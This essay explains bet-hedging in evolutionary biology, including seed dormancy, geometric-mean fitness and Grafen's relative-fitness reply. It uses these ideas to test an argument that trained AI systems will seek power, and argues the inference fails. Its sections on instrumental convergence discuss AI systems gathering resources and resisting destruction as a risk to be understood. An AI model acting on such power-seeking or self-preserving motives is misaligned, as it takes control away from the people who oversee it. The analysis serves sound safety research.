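# Bet-hedging by lineages, the motives of individuals, and what they imply about power-seeking AI

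## Bet-hedging, levels of selection and the inference to AI

In evolutionary biology, bet-hedging is a strategy that does slightly worse than its rivals on average but loses much less in a bad year. Biologists first used it to explain why some seeds of desert plants stay dormant even when it rains, and have since applied it to bacteria, fungi and animals whose habits look wasteful in any single season. If evolution in unpredictable environments has so often produced reserves and fallbacks, an artificial intelligence (AI) system in an unpredictable world might come to seek them too, and a system that gathers enough of them has power over the people around it. Whether biology supports that conclusion depends on whether the hedging is done by the individual organism or by the hereditary type it carries.

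### Genotypes, lineages and levels of selection

In this debate, a genotype is a heritable type that many individuals share, and a lineage is the successive generations of individuals with the same genotype. Fitness is reproductive success. An individual's fitness can be measured by counting its offspring. A genotype's fitness has to summarize the reproductive success of many individuals over many generations, so it may not match the prospects of any one of them.

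A level of selection is the kind of entity (gene, individual, group) whose differences in success drive an evolutionary change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) starts with a herd of deer in which the faster ones escape predators more often and leave more offspring, so the herd's average speed rises over the generations. In the philosopher David Hull's terms, the deer are "interactors" because they meet the predators, their genes are "replicators" because copies of them pass down the generations, and the lineage is the entity that evolves.

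The entry distinguishes several questions that biologists have often confused: which entity interacts with the environment, which one benefits in the long run, and which one has the resulting adaptation. According to the entry, a common mistake is to assume that any entity on which selection acts must also have an adaptation. It is easy to make a similar mistake about bet-hedging, because a lineage can benefit from a pattern across its members even when no single member has the property that the pattern shows.

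### Two kinds of average

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) asks which of two types natural selection would favour. Every member of type A leaves 5 offspring each year. A member of type B leaves either 9 or 1, with equal chances. The arithmetic mean fitness, the average number of offspring across environments, is 5 for both types.

Suppose that one coin flip each year decides for all the Bs together. Over one good year and one bad year, a single B then has 9 × 1 = 9 descendants, while a single A has 5 × 5 = 25. Because growth multiplies from year to year, the right measure is geometric mean fitness, the constant yearly growth factor that would produce the same total growth. It is 3 for B (the square root of 9) and 5 for A. After five good and five bad years, one B has 59,049 descendants and one A has 9,765,625, and in the long run the As take over.

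The *expected* number of Bs equals the expected number of As at every future date, but the figure for B depends on rare runs of good years. After ten years, more than a third of it comes from the one chance in 1,024 that every year was good, and in about 19 cases out of 20 the Bs have fallen behind. Okasha stresses that a type's success relative to its rivals is what matters in evolution. Biologists express this as relative fitness, an individual's offspring number divided by the population average in the same environment.

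If each B instead flips its own coin, about half the Bs in a large population leave 9 offspring and half leave 1 every year. The type as a whole multiplies by about 5, and neither type gains on the other.

Economists have names for the difference. Aggregate risk strikes all bearers of a genotype at once, as a very harsh winter does. Idiosyncratic risk falls on each individual independently, as most predation does. Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes. Approximate formulas that the geneticist John Gillespie published in 1977 show how much hangs on the distinction. Under idiosyncratic risk, a type's fitness is its expected offspring number minus the variance divided by the population size, a penalty that all but vanishes in a large population. Under aggregate risk the penalty is half the variance, however large the population. (The formulas suit small variances; B's is far too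 big for them.)

A single B gets 9 or 1 with equal probability in both versions of the story. The versions differ only in how correlated its luck is with that of the other Bs, and that correlation alone determines whether its type loses out.

### Hedging and its price

Type A is safer than type B and has the same average, so it isn't bet-hedging in the strict sense. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, define bet-hedging as a strategy that raises geometric mean fitness at the level of the genotype while lowering arithmetic mean fitness. Type A would fit this definition if it left only 4 offspring a year. Its arithmetic mean would then be lower than B's (4 against 5), but it would still win under aggregate risk because its geometric mean would be higher (4 against 3).

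Conservative bet-hedging makes every individual play safe. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) models a choice between a safe option that always yields 1.8 and a risky one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. When individuals choose once per lifetime and all risk-takers get the same outcome, the geometric mean of the risky option is only about 0.87. Selection then favours the safe option, although its average payoff is a tenth lower.

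Diversified bet-hedging produces individuals that differ, so that they do not all fail together. Suppose that a plant can make two kinds of seed. Wet-year seeds leave 6 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one; dry-year seeds leave 2 in a dry year and none in a wet one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A lineage with only wet-year seeds has the highest arithmetic mean, 3, and dies out in the first dry year. If a share *f* of the seeds is of the wet-year kind, the lineage multiplies by 6*f* in wet years and by 2(1 − *f*) in dry ones. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

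½ log 6*f* + ½ log 2(1 − *f*)

This is highest at *f* = ½. The half-and-half lineage triples in wet years and stays the same size in dry ones, so its arithmetic mean is only 2 but its geometric mean is about 1.7.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation and adds the condition that members of the lineage must differ from one another within the same year. If a single coin flip determined the type of every seed at once, no mixture could outgrow the better of the two pure types.

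Insurance and plasticity are also responses to uncertainty, and both are easy to confuse with bet-hedging. Insurance is a reserve or safety margin that raises an individual's own expected fitness, such as the extra fat that a small bird stores when winter temperatures vary more. The fat raises the bird's arithmetic mean fitness, so bet-hedging isn't needed to explain it. Plasticity is an individual's capacity to change its form or behaviour in response to cues. According to *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), bet-hedging is especially useful when plasticity fails because organisms cannot sense a change in the environment, or because sensing it would reduce their fitness too much.

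Biologists do not always respect these boundaries. In their 2019 paper, Haaland and colleagues complain that researchers invoke diversified bet-hedging for any variation in a trait, without checking that the variation makes the genotype's fitness steadier but lower on average. *Adaptive noise* notes that researchers, especially those who study microbes, are similarly quick to interpret random variation as bet-hedging. The theory is also unsettled. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that a high geometric mean is not the same as a high chance of long-term survival, and it remains an open question which of the possible hedging strategies natural selection would favor.

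### Training and power-seeking

Developers make most current AI systems by gradient training, which adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, in small steps in the direction that improves its average score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this as a form of optimization and cites the famous precedent of evolution, which "optimized" humans to leave offspring but produced people who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity, and use contraception. Given this comparison, it is natural to look to biology for hints about what training will produce, although selection and training average over different things.

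Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, influence or options beyond what the task requires. It doesn't require a wish to dominate. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system keeps its options open because doing so helps with whatever goal it has. Part of the benefit is option value, which is what an agent gains by delaying a choice until it knows more.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including power. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to fetch coffee will both fail if someone destroys them, so both have a reason to survive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions resources, information, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping options open as other candidates for such means. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021)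 bases an argument for catastrophic risk on such incentives, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves theorems about when keeping options open is optimal.

### The inference from evolution to AI

With these terms in place, the argument from biology runs as follows.

1. The world is unpredictable, even to a very capable AI.
2. Evolution in unpredictable environments favoured flexibility and hedging.
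3. So optimization under unpredictability yields agents that keep options and reserves.
4. So a trained AI, itself a product of optimization, will seek options and reserves.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its steps have defenders, but none of the writers discussed here asserts the whole argument, and some would reject steps in it.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to defend the claim about unpredictability. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even unlimited intelligence cannot forecast the details for long from imperfect measurements, and each improvement in precision extends the forecast only a little. For the weather, their stock example, they put the useful limit at about ten days. That limit now looks less firm. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*,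 used an AI weather model to search for better starting conditions and got skilful predictions out to 33 days. Their search depended on already knowing how the weather turned out, and it is still unknown whether anyone can find such starting conditions in real time. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the accuracy of AI forecasts to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions affect the large scale without reproducing their rapid error growth. An agent can also control a system that it cannot forecast, or choose a plan that does not depend on the forecast. So the premise holds in a modest form. A very capable AI may see much further ahead than people do, but it will still meet events that it did not foresee.

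Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) state the premise about evolution in full in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. Knightian uncertainty is the kind to which nobody can attach probabilities. They describe ways of living, such as those of dinosaur-sized reptiles and small mammals, as implicit bets on the future, which later events test and often eliminate. But their conclusion about AI is nearly the opposite of what the inference needs. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its expected reward, usually assumes that the world after training will match the world during training, so they think it tends to produce fragile systems. In one of their examples, spare fuel on an aeroplane is a slight disadvantage on a normal flight and a great help on an abnormal one. An optimizer that met only normal flights would leave the spare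 fuel behind. If that is right, an unpredictable world leads training to favour reserves only if the surprises occur during training.

The conclusion about agents is closest to a view in Levinstein and Rushing's *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023). They argue that an AI with a distant goal generally has reason to seek "goal robust power", a position from which it can still succeed if things go wrong. For example, a traveller taking a bus to the airport has more of this power if they could pay for a taxi should the bus break down. Levinstein and Rushing are much less sure that such an AI would try to control the resources people depend on, because that would depend on its particular goal and abilities. Their argument is based on what planning requires and does not involve bet-hedging.

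Lo and Zhao apply the mathematics of bet-hedging to AI, but their result does not fit the inference well. The individual in their model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A lineage consists of the instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Aggregate risk comes from failures in the weights, data or infrastructure that a whole lineage shares. Each instance either puts all its resources into replication or spends some of them on serving humans. After a failure, humans tend to restore the instances that served them.

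In the simplest case, humans reward service only by restoring instances after a failure, they never misjudge which instances served them, and lineages cannot restore themselves. If *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation and *c* is the fraction of an instance's resources that service uses, selection favours lineages in which a share *p*/*c* of instances serve (or all of them, if *p* exceeds *c*). When failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and service uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, one instance in five serves. The hedge in this model is helpfulness, which is close to the opposite of power-seeking, and it fades as lineages become able to recover without human aid. The mixture of serving and non-serving instances spreads because lineages that have it grow faster, and Lo and Zhao do not assume that any AI reasons about the risk.

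### The objection

A common reply to such arguments is that AI systems did not evolve. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that natural selection gave organisms an inner drive to maintain themselves and acquire resources, and that language models, which produce outputs for others, lack this drive. *The Selfish Machine* discusses the related objection that attributing a hunger for power to AI is "biomorphism", and the reply that instrumental convergence does not require natural selection.

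A different objection would hold even if training closely resembled evolution. Bet-hedging is a property of genotypes over generations, and the individuals that carry it out are often randomized or dormant. In the example of the two kinds of seed, each seed is suited to one kind of year and dies in the other. No seed keeps a reserve or holds an option open; the lineage is safe because its members are exposed to different dangers. The inference therefore shifts between its second and third steps from what selection favours in a lineage to what an individual agent will try to get. An AI that set out to gather resources would be an individual with a motive, and the success of bet-hedging is not evidence about individuals or their motives.

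There are four possible responses to the objection that the genotype hedges but the individual does not. The first is to accept it. Some evolutionary theorists instead reply that individuals still act as if they were maximizing their own expected relative fitness, even when the risk is aggregate. A third response, from behavioural ecology, is that individual animals do keep reserves and avoid risk, for reasons unrelated to bet-hedging, such as insurance. Finally, many who worry about power-seeking AI can drop the biology, since they think the argument always rested on instrumental convergence.

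## The case that the genotype hedges and the individual does not

Biologists first used bet-hedging to explain seed dormancy in desert annuals, plants that live for one season and last from year to year only as seed. Their dormant seeds are the standard example of a reserve in nature, so they are a fair test of the objection. If each dormant seed were protecting its own future, there would be some support for inferring motives from bet-hedging.

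### Cohen's model of dormant seeds

In 1966 Cohen, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, and yield a number of new seeds that depends on conditions that year, or stay dormant and gradually lose viability. The problem was to find the fraction that should germinate each year if the line is to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Call that fraction *g*, the chance that a dormant seed survives to the next year *s*, and the yield of a germinated seed *Y*. The seeds have no forecast, and the whole lineage meets the same weather. Each year it multiplies by

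*gY* + (1 − *g*)*s*

The following numbers are illustrative, not Cohen's. Good and bad years are equally likely. A germinated seed leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives with probability 0.8. If a fraction *g* of seeds germinates each year, the lineage multiplies by 0.8 + 9.2*g* in good years and by 0.8(1 − *g*) in bad ones. Its long-run growth factor per year is the square root of their product.

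| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 2.64 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| 0.46 | 5.00 | 0.43 | 2.72 | 1.47 |
| 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.16 | 4.16 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean keeps rising as more seeds germinate, until all of them do. Long-run growth peaks at about 1.47 a year, when about 46 per cent germinate. It falls to zero when all of them do, because a lineage without dormant seeds dies out in its first bad year. Rees (1994) points out that a genotype that never germinates also dies out, because its seeds perish in the ground.

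If good years come with probability *p* and bad years yield nothing, the best fraction is (*pY* − *s*)/(*Y* − *s*). For large yields this is close to *p*, a result Rees credits to Cohen. With 100 seeds per plant instead of 10, the best fraction in the example would be just under half.

Some dormancy improves a lineage's long-run growth only if the harmonic mean of a germinated seed's yield is below *s*. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so one very low yield can pull it far down. Suppose that germinated seeds in the example left half a seed each, on average, in bad years. The harmonic mean of 10 and 0.5 is about 0.95, which is above the example's *s* of 0.8. The best lineage would then germinate all its seeds, even though yields would still vary twentyfold and unpredictably from year to year. The hedge is therefore a response to near-total failure that strikes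 the whole lineage at once, and unpredictability alone doesn't favor it.

### What a seed stands to gain

On average, a germinating seed leaves 5 seeds for the next year, while a dormant one, which can leave only itself, leaves 0.8. If every seed did whatever maximized its own expected number of descendants, every seed would germinate, and the first bad year would kill them all. A lineage in which 46 per cent of seeds germinate each year grows about 49-fold over five good years and five bad ones.

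A dormant seed has four chances in five of surviving to the next year, whereas a germinating seed has only an even chance of leaving any descendants. If the seeds all preferred safety, they would all stay dormant, since they face the same odds, and the lineage would shrink by a fifth every year. In the lineage that outcompetes the others, 46 seeds in 100 germinate and 54 stay dormant, even though they have the same soil, the same genes and the same lack of information. No preference shared by all the seeds would divide them like that unless it left each of them exactly indifferent.

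A dormant seed in Cohen's model also gains no option value, because it learns nothing by waiting. It has the same probability of germinating each spring, and if it stays dormant in a good year, it misses that year's chance to reproduce.

The lottery makes an individual seed's prospects more variable relative to their average. Before its fate is settled, a seed in the best lineage can expect to leave 2.7 seeds, with a standard deviation of about 4.0, or one and a half times the average. In the lineage where all seeds germinate, the standard deviation equals the average. For the lineage as a whole, hedging reduces the standard deviation from 100 to 84 per cent of the average.

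Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion*, studied individuals that do have attitudes to risk, as people do, and worked out which attitudes would maximize long-run growth when the risk is aggregate. They found that members of the fastest-growing population differ in how risk-averse they are. The least risk-averse are indifferent between a gamble and receiving its arithmetic mean for certain, and the most risk-averse are indifferent between a gamble and receiving its harmonic mean. The same two averages mark the range in which Cohen's seeds should divide. This gives the inference some support, since nobody in that population seeks risk. But its members' attitudes range from neutral to very cautious, and a population whose members were all equally cautious would grow more slowly.

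### Coin-flipping and the claim of sacrifice

A mixture of fates is hard to maintain by ordinary inheritance. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, illustrates this with hypothetical rabbits that live where it snows in half of all winters. White rabbits triple in number in snowy winters and hold steady in the rest, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten typical years, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold, but a population that was half white and half dark at the start of every winter would grow 1,024-fold. If the rabbits inherited their colour, a single snowy winter would turn an even split into three white rabbits for each dark one, so something has to reset the mixture every year.

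Cooper and R. H. Kaplan proposed in 1982 that the solution was a single genotype that leaves colour to chance. The genes set the odds, and some accident of development determines each animal's colour. For a behavioural trait, the accident might be a random cue that the animal acts on by instinct. They called this adaptive coin-flipping. *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to plants that draw their germination strategy at random and independently of one another. Something similar happens in bacteria, where the few cells that survive an antibiotic have switched at random into a slow-growing state before the drug arrives (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020, *Non-genetic variability*).

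A genotype can benefit from producing two types in unequal proportions, even when one type does better on average. In another version of Cooper's example, dark rabbits only double in the winters that suit them. The expected yearly growth is then 2-fold for a white rabbit's line and 1.5-fold for a dark one's. A genotype that makes three-quarters of its bearers white and the rest dark still grows 298-fold in ten typical years, against 243-fold for pure white. A mutant that was always white would grow 20 per cent faster than the mixture in snowy winters and 20 per cent slower in the others, a net loss of 4 per cent over one winter of each kind. Selection therefore favours the genotype that keeps producing some dark rabbits. Cooper calls these rabbits "the losers of a forced gamble" and the arrangement coin-flipping altruism.

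Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann made a similar claim in a 1987 review of bet-hedging. Populations often contain several types because each does well when it is rare, and in that case the types end up equally successful. Seger and Brockmann thought real risk-spreading was different, because some of the individuals it produces may be "truly worse off than others, by almost any standard". Grafen, the main critic of this claim, quotes the sentence in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* and holds that the types are equally successful if one measures offspring relative to the rest of the population.

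Simons (2002), in *The continuity of microevolution and macroevolution*, objects to the word "sacrifice" for a different reason. He argues that the geometric mean is the general rule, whereas biologists tend to treat it as a special rule for variable environments and the arithmetic mean as the normal one. The mistake is easy to make because the two means coincide in a constant environment. Selection never maximized expected fitness within a generation, so a lineage that hedges gives up nothing that selection would otherwise have secured.

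That is a good point about selection, but a dark rabbit can still expect fewer offspring than its white sibling. "Altruism" also fits poorly. An altruist in the usual biological sense benefits another animal at a cost to itself, such as by giving an alarm call. The dark rabbit's color puts it at a disadvantage in half of all winters, but the rabbit does nothing for the white ones.

In these cases selection has built a randomizing device with well-adjusted odds, and the mechanism could be quite crude. ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko (2020), in *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments*, mention that a mother plant might vary the timing of germination within a season by provisioning her seeds unequally. Such a device requires no belief about the weather, desire for descendants or drive to stay alive. Biologists' vocabulary can obscure this. Okasha notes that behavioural ecologists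 standardly say a plant must "choose" whether to germinate this year or wait, and that choice in this sense requires only plasticity, not sophisticated cognition. They use "bet", "hedge" and "strategy" in the same way. Someone who meets these words in an argument about AI may well assume a motive that the seed doesn't have.

Donaldson-Matasci (2011), in *The adaptive value of developmental plasticity in response to individually observed cues*, found that selection in an unpredictable environment often does not favour individuals that are better at reading the signs. If each individual misreads the cue independently, the errors spread the lineage across several fates, much as a coin toss would. The developmental strategy can then do well on average even though each individual predicts badly. Selection for greater accuracy would matter for the inference, because an agent that gathers information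 before it commits itself is keeping its options open in the ordinary sense.

A lineage's hedge can also lead individuals to take bigger risks. ten Brink and colleagues extended Cohen's model to cover the date of germination as well as the year. Seeds that sprout early in the season yield more if conditions are already favourable and die if they are not. If early sprouting triples the yield, half of all seasons start favourably, and the other values match the researchers' main illustration, their formula gives a best share of early sprouters of 25 per cent without dormancy. The share rises to 43 per cent if four-fifths of the seeds stay dormant each year. The dormant seeds insure the lineage against a bad start, so those that germinate can take a bigger risk. In the full model, greater unpredictability, in the form of frequent bad years, leads lineages to evolve high dormancy combined with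 early sprouting.

### Whose variance counts

Perhaps the individual that hedges is the mother plant. She seems to spread her risks by giving her offspring different fates, although no single seed spreads its own.

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, test this intuition with an animal that lays two eggs. Each nest floods with probability one half, independently of the others. A mother who puts both eggs in one nest has either 0 or 2 surviving young. If she uses two nests, she has 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The average is 1 in either case, but using two nests halves the variance. Because the risk is idiosyncratic, this lower variance gives no selective advantage in a large, well-mixed population. If building the second nest even slightly reduced the expected number of surviving young, selection would oppose it.

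Grafen gives an example of aggregate risk. Some offspring can survive only a wet season and others only a dry one, and each season is equally likely. Mothers of one type always divide their effort equally between the two kinds of offspring. Mothers of another type randomize. In the limiting case, each tosses a coin and puts all her effort into one kind, so about half of them lose their entire brood every year. In a very large population the two types do equally well, because about half of the second type's total effort always goes into each kind of offspring. So it makes no difference to selection whether the individual mother hedges, provided that her genotype does.

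Starrfelt and Kokko give a general account of what is going on. They split the variance in a genotype's fitness into two factors, the variance in the fitness of a single individual (σ²) and the correlation between the fitnesses of two individuals of that genotype in the same year (ρ). If μ is the arithmetic mean, then

geometric mean fitness ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

A genotype can raise its long-run growth by lowering either the variance in individual fitness or the correlation in fitness between its bearers, and it can let one rise if the other falls far enough. In the main example, all plants of a wet-year genotype have a fitness of 1 in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones. A mixed genotype makes 44 per cent of its bearers dry-year specialists, with a fitness of 1 in dry years and 0.58 in wet ones. The variance for an individual is slightly higher under the mixed genotype, at 0.042 rather than 0.040, but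 the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.01, so the variance for the genotype falls about a hundredfold. The geometric mean rises from 0.775 to 0.795, and the mixed genotype takes over even though each of its bearers faces slightly more risk.

Starrfelt and Kokko likewise read Cohen's model as showing that dormancy works because it lowers the correlation among the seeds of a lineage. In the worked example above, the correlation falls from 1 to about a third.

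The correlation depends on the environment as well as on the genes. Suppose each year has a mix of wet and dry patches instead of being uniformly wet or dry, with three-quarters of the patches wet in some years and three-quarters dry in others. Bearers of a specialist genotype then land in different conditions, and the correlation between them is only a quarter even without a hedge. The best share of dry-year specialists falls from 44 per cent to about 30. If the proportions are the same every year, the correlation almost disappears, and any disadvantage of diversifying outweighs the benefit. Biologists have often sorted these cases into hedging "between" and "within" generations, but Starrfelt and Kokko treat them as the ends of a continuum, since most environments vary in both space and time. Organisms can also change where they fall on this continuum. A plant whose seeds travel far already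 exposes them to different conditions, so it has less need of dormancy.

The objection applies fully only when a genotype hedges by reducing the correlation between its members' fitnesses. Conservative bet-hedging reduces σ², the variance in each individual's fitness, so each individual does play safe. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, 2008) makes the same distinction, describing the generalist's strategy as one that individuals use and the mixture of specialists as one that genotypes use.

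The mathematics alone does not determine who is hedging. Levien and colleagues trace it to a gambling problem that John Kelly solved in 1956. A gambler wins each race with probability *p* and doubles the stake on a win. Betting the whole purse every time gives the highest expected return but is certain to ruin the gambler eventually. The purse grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets a fraction 2*p* − 1 of it each time, which is one-fifth when *p* is 0.6. Here an individual deliberately keeps a reserve, because the same person bears the results of every race. Cooper's essay describes a similar investor, who splits a sum between two countries and rebalances it at the end of each year.

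The same formula applies to a gambler and a genotype because both depend on something that compounds. But the gambler is betting his own money, whereas a genotype has no owner. Grafen says that the body of individuals sharing a genotype "does not make decisions". An agent that carried its own gains and losses through a long series of gambles would have Kelly's reason to hold something back. That reason would come from the agent's circumstances and doesn't depend on whether any plant evolved dormant seeds.

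### Is this a question about levels of selection?

Hedging benefits the lineage but leaves individuals worse off. Describing this as a difference in levels of selection is misleading if it suggests group selection. In the classic argument for group selection, altruists do worse than their selfish neighbours within every group but persist because groups with many altruists outgrow groups with few. Cohen's model has no groups. The seeds of the hedging genotype can be scattered among those of its rivals over the whole desert. The hedgers still leave more descendants over a run of years, and the rival genotype dwindles. Cooper likewise says that coin-flipping altruism does not need group selection, kinship or reciprocity.

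Kinship is the more debatable exclusion, because all the bearers of the genotype share it by descent. But Cooper is right that the mechanism doesn't require relatives to help one another or even to meet. If the bearers of a genotype counted as a "group", every case in which one heritable type replaces another would be group selection, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of selection from another.

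Selection acts on differences among genotypes here, as it does when faster deer replace slower ones, but here we have to look at the average and variance of the genotype rather than the individual. Although a typical deer's prospects are a good guide to those of its type, a typical seed's are not, because facts about a single seed don't include the correlation among seeds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between the entity that meets the environment, the one that benefits and the one that has the adaptation. In this case, the seed meets the drought and the lineage benefits. Individuals do have a part in the adaptation, because every seed carries the randomizing device that gives it a certain probability of germinating, which selection has adjusted. But only the lineage is hedged, because its protection from ruin comes from many such draws.

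Simons proposes extending the reasoning from genotypes to species and whole families. A strategy that does best over ten ordinary years may disappear in the eleventh, and Simons argues that this happens on every timescale, up to mass extinctions. The argument requires that more severe events be rarer, that survival depend on traits, and that related species share those traits. Simons cites evidence for all three but grants that they need further study, and knows of no mechanism by which a large group of related species could diversify its bets as a plant does. The clearest cases are traits of individual organisms that proved useful in a disaster. Some planktonic algae that depend on light survived the global darkness at the end of the Cretaceous because they had a resting stage, which had evolved in response to local spells of low light.

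Stephen Jay Gould argued that creatures cannot prepare for catastrophes so far apart, and concluded that mass extinctions must follow their own rules. Simons rejects that conclusion, and the argument does not require any creature to prepare. If a period of darkness kills off the lineages without a resting stage, those that remain will have one, whatever it originally evolved for. On this view, the benefit of a hedge may arrive millions of years after the individuals that carried it have died, so the benefit is an even poorer guide to what any of them was trying to get.

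## The reply that individuals still maximize relative fitness

Grafen accepts that the genotype with the highest geometric mean fitness wins in the long run, but denies that this makes the individual irrelevant. Biologists often describe an organism as an agent that picks whatever is best for itself. Grafen calls this the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy, and considers it legitimate when a model of changing gene frequencies and a model of self-interested choosers give the same result. For decades biologists had agreed that the two models give different results when the environment varies from year to year. A dormant seed in Cohen's model, for example, doesn't maximize its expected number of offspring. Grafen replies that it maximizes its relative fitness instead.

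### Relative fitness and the geometric mean

In 1995 John McNamara and two other pairs of researchers published the mathematics behind this reply, and four years later Grafen drew the conclusion about individuals. The quantity in question is expected relative fitness. Let *p*(*e*) be the probability that next year's environment is *e*, *r*(*e*) the average number of offspring that an individual's strategy yields in that environment, and *R*(*e*) the average for the whole population. The individual's score is the sum, over all possible environments, of

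*p*(*e*) × *r*(*e*) / *R*(*e*)

This is an ordinary arithmetic mean of relative rather than absolute offspring numbers. Grafen divides by the population average because an individual's share of the species' future descendants is what counts in the long run, and the shares always add up to the same total. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of it, a larger share than a thousand offspring in a population of a million. An offspring therefore counts for more in a year when others leave few.

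The strategy with the highest geometric mean fitness is the one against which no alternative scores above 1. A population's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of *R*. If a small fraction *ε* of the population switches to another strategy with yield *r*, the logarithm in each environment changes by about *ε*(*r*/*R* − 1). The average change across environments is positive whenever the newcomers' score exceeds 1. A mixture that included some of them would then grow faster, so the original strategy wasn't the best available. Individuals who follow the best strategy score exactly 1, and none of them could raise that score by behaving differently.

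Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extend the idea to populations with several classes of individual in fluctuating proportions. They find that selection still acts only through the arithmetic expectation of fitness, provided one values offspring in the right way.

### Scoring the seeds

In the seed dormancy example, the fastest-growing lineage germinates about 46 per cent of its seeds and multiplies by 5.0 in good years and by 0.435 in bad ones. A germinating seed leaves 10 seeds in a good year, twice the population average, and none in a bad year, so its expected relative fitness is the mean of 2 and 0, which is 1.0. A dormant seed leaves 0.8 of a seed on average in either kind of year, which is 0.16 times the population average in a good year and 1.84 times the average in a bad one, so its expected relative fitness is also 1.0.

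The scores are equal only at this fraction:

| Fraction germinating | Score of a germinating seed | Score of a dormant seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.55 |

By this measure the lineage sacrifices neither kind of seed. Cooper's dark rabbits, the supposed losers of a forced gamble, also match the average overall, because they leave 0.4 times the average number of offspring in snowy winters and 1.6 times the average in the others. Grafen remarks that offspring produced for a rare eventuality "may regret that their day of glory is unlikely to arise", but that their relative success if it does arise is large enough to make up exactly for its rarity.

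A dormant seed has a four-in-five chance of surviving the year, whether the year is good or bad. Its relative fitness rises more than tenfold in a bad year because the germinating seeds around it have died. Grafen calls relative fitness the natural standard for judging who is well off, and it is the right standard for explaining why dormancy persists. But the rise doesn't show that the seed has gained anything. A dormant seed leaves far fewer descendants on average than a germinating one, though in bad years its descendants make up a larger share of the survivors. The dispute over "sacrifice" is partly about which of these facts should decide whether the word applies.

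A harder problem for the reply is that, at the balance point, a seed has an expected relative fitness of 1 whether it germinates or waits. Self-interest of this kind gives it no reason to prefer either, so the lottery is still needed to divide the seeds. Expected relative fitness also fails to predict which lineage will win. If a rare type germinates 80 per cent of its seeds in a population where everyone else germinates 46 per cent, it gains 63 per cent on the others in a good year and loses 63 per cent in a bad one, so its expected relative fitness is also 1. After one year of each kind, though, it has lost 40 per cent of its share. Both figures are correct, but only the 40 per cent loss explains why the hedging lineage takes over. *Musing on Means*, an article in the philosophy of science, examines this relation between expected relative success and later evolutionary success.

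Okasha gives another description of the same optimum, also due to McNamara. It distorts the probabilities, giving extra weight to years in which the population does badly, instead of dividing offspring numbers by the population average. For the seeds, the weight on a bad year rises from 50 to 92 per cent. A seed that believed those odds would expect 0.8 offspring from germinating (8 per cent of 10) and 0.8 from staying dormant, and again would have no reason to prefer either. Although seeds have no states of mind, their behaviour fits two quite different ones. They behave as if they had accurate beliefs and cared about their share of the population, but also as if they were far too pessimistic about the weather and cared only about their own offspring.

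### No premium on caution

According to the reply, individuals still maximize expected relative fitness, but this does not make them cautious. Grafen describes two types of mother: one divides her effort equally between wet-season and dry-season offspring, and the other puts all of it into one kind, chosen by a coin toss. These are the ends (*t* = 0 and *t* = ½) of a range in which the coin decides whether a mother puts a share ½ + *t* or ½ − *t* of her effort into wet-season offspring. The variance of her output is *t*², but her expected relative fitness is the same for every value of *t*.

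Reckless mothers can even displace careful ones. Suppose every resident mother always puts 60 per cent of her effort into wet-season offspring and 40 per cent into dry-season ones. A newcomer who tosses a coin and puts all her effort into one type loses her entire brood half the time. Yet mothers of her type have an expected relative fitness of about 1.04, because on average they divide their effort equally and the residents don't. Grafen concludes that the importance biologists had attached to variance in an individual's number of offspring "is actually wrong".

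Only the variance in the genotype's total output matters, but Grafen doesn't treat the genotype as an agent, and he adds that biologists don't recognize design and adaptation at that level. On his view, saying that the genotype hedges applies the language of decisions to something that doesn't decide. The individual doesn't hedge either, because it is a maximizer with no reason to reduce its own risk.

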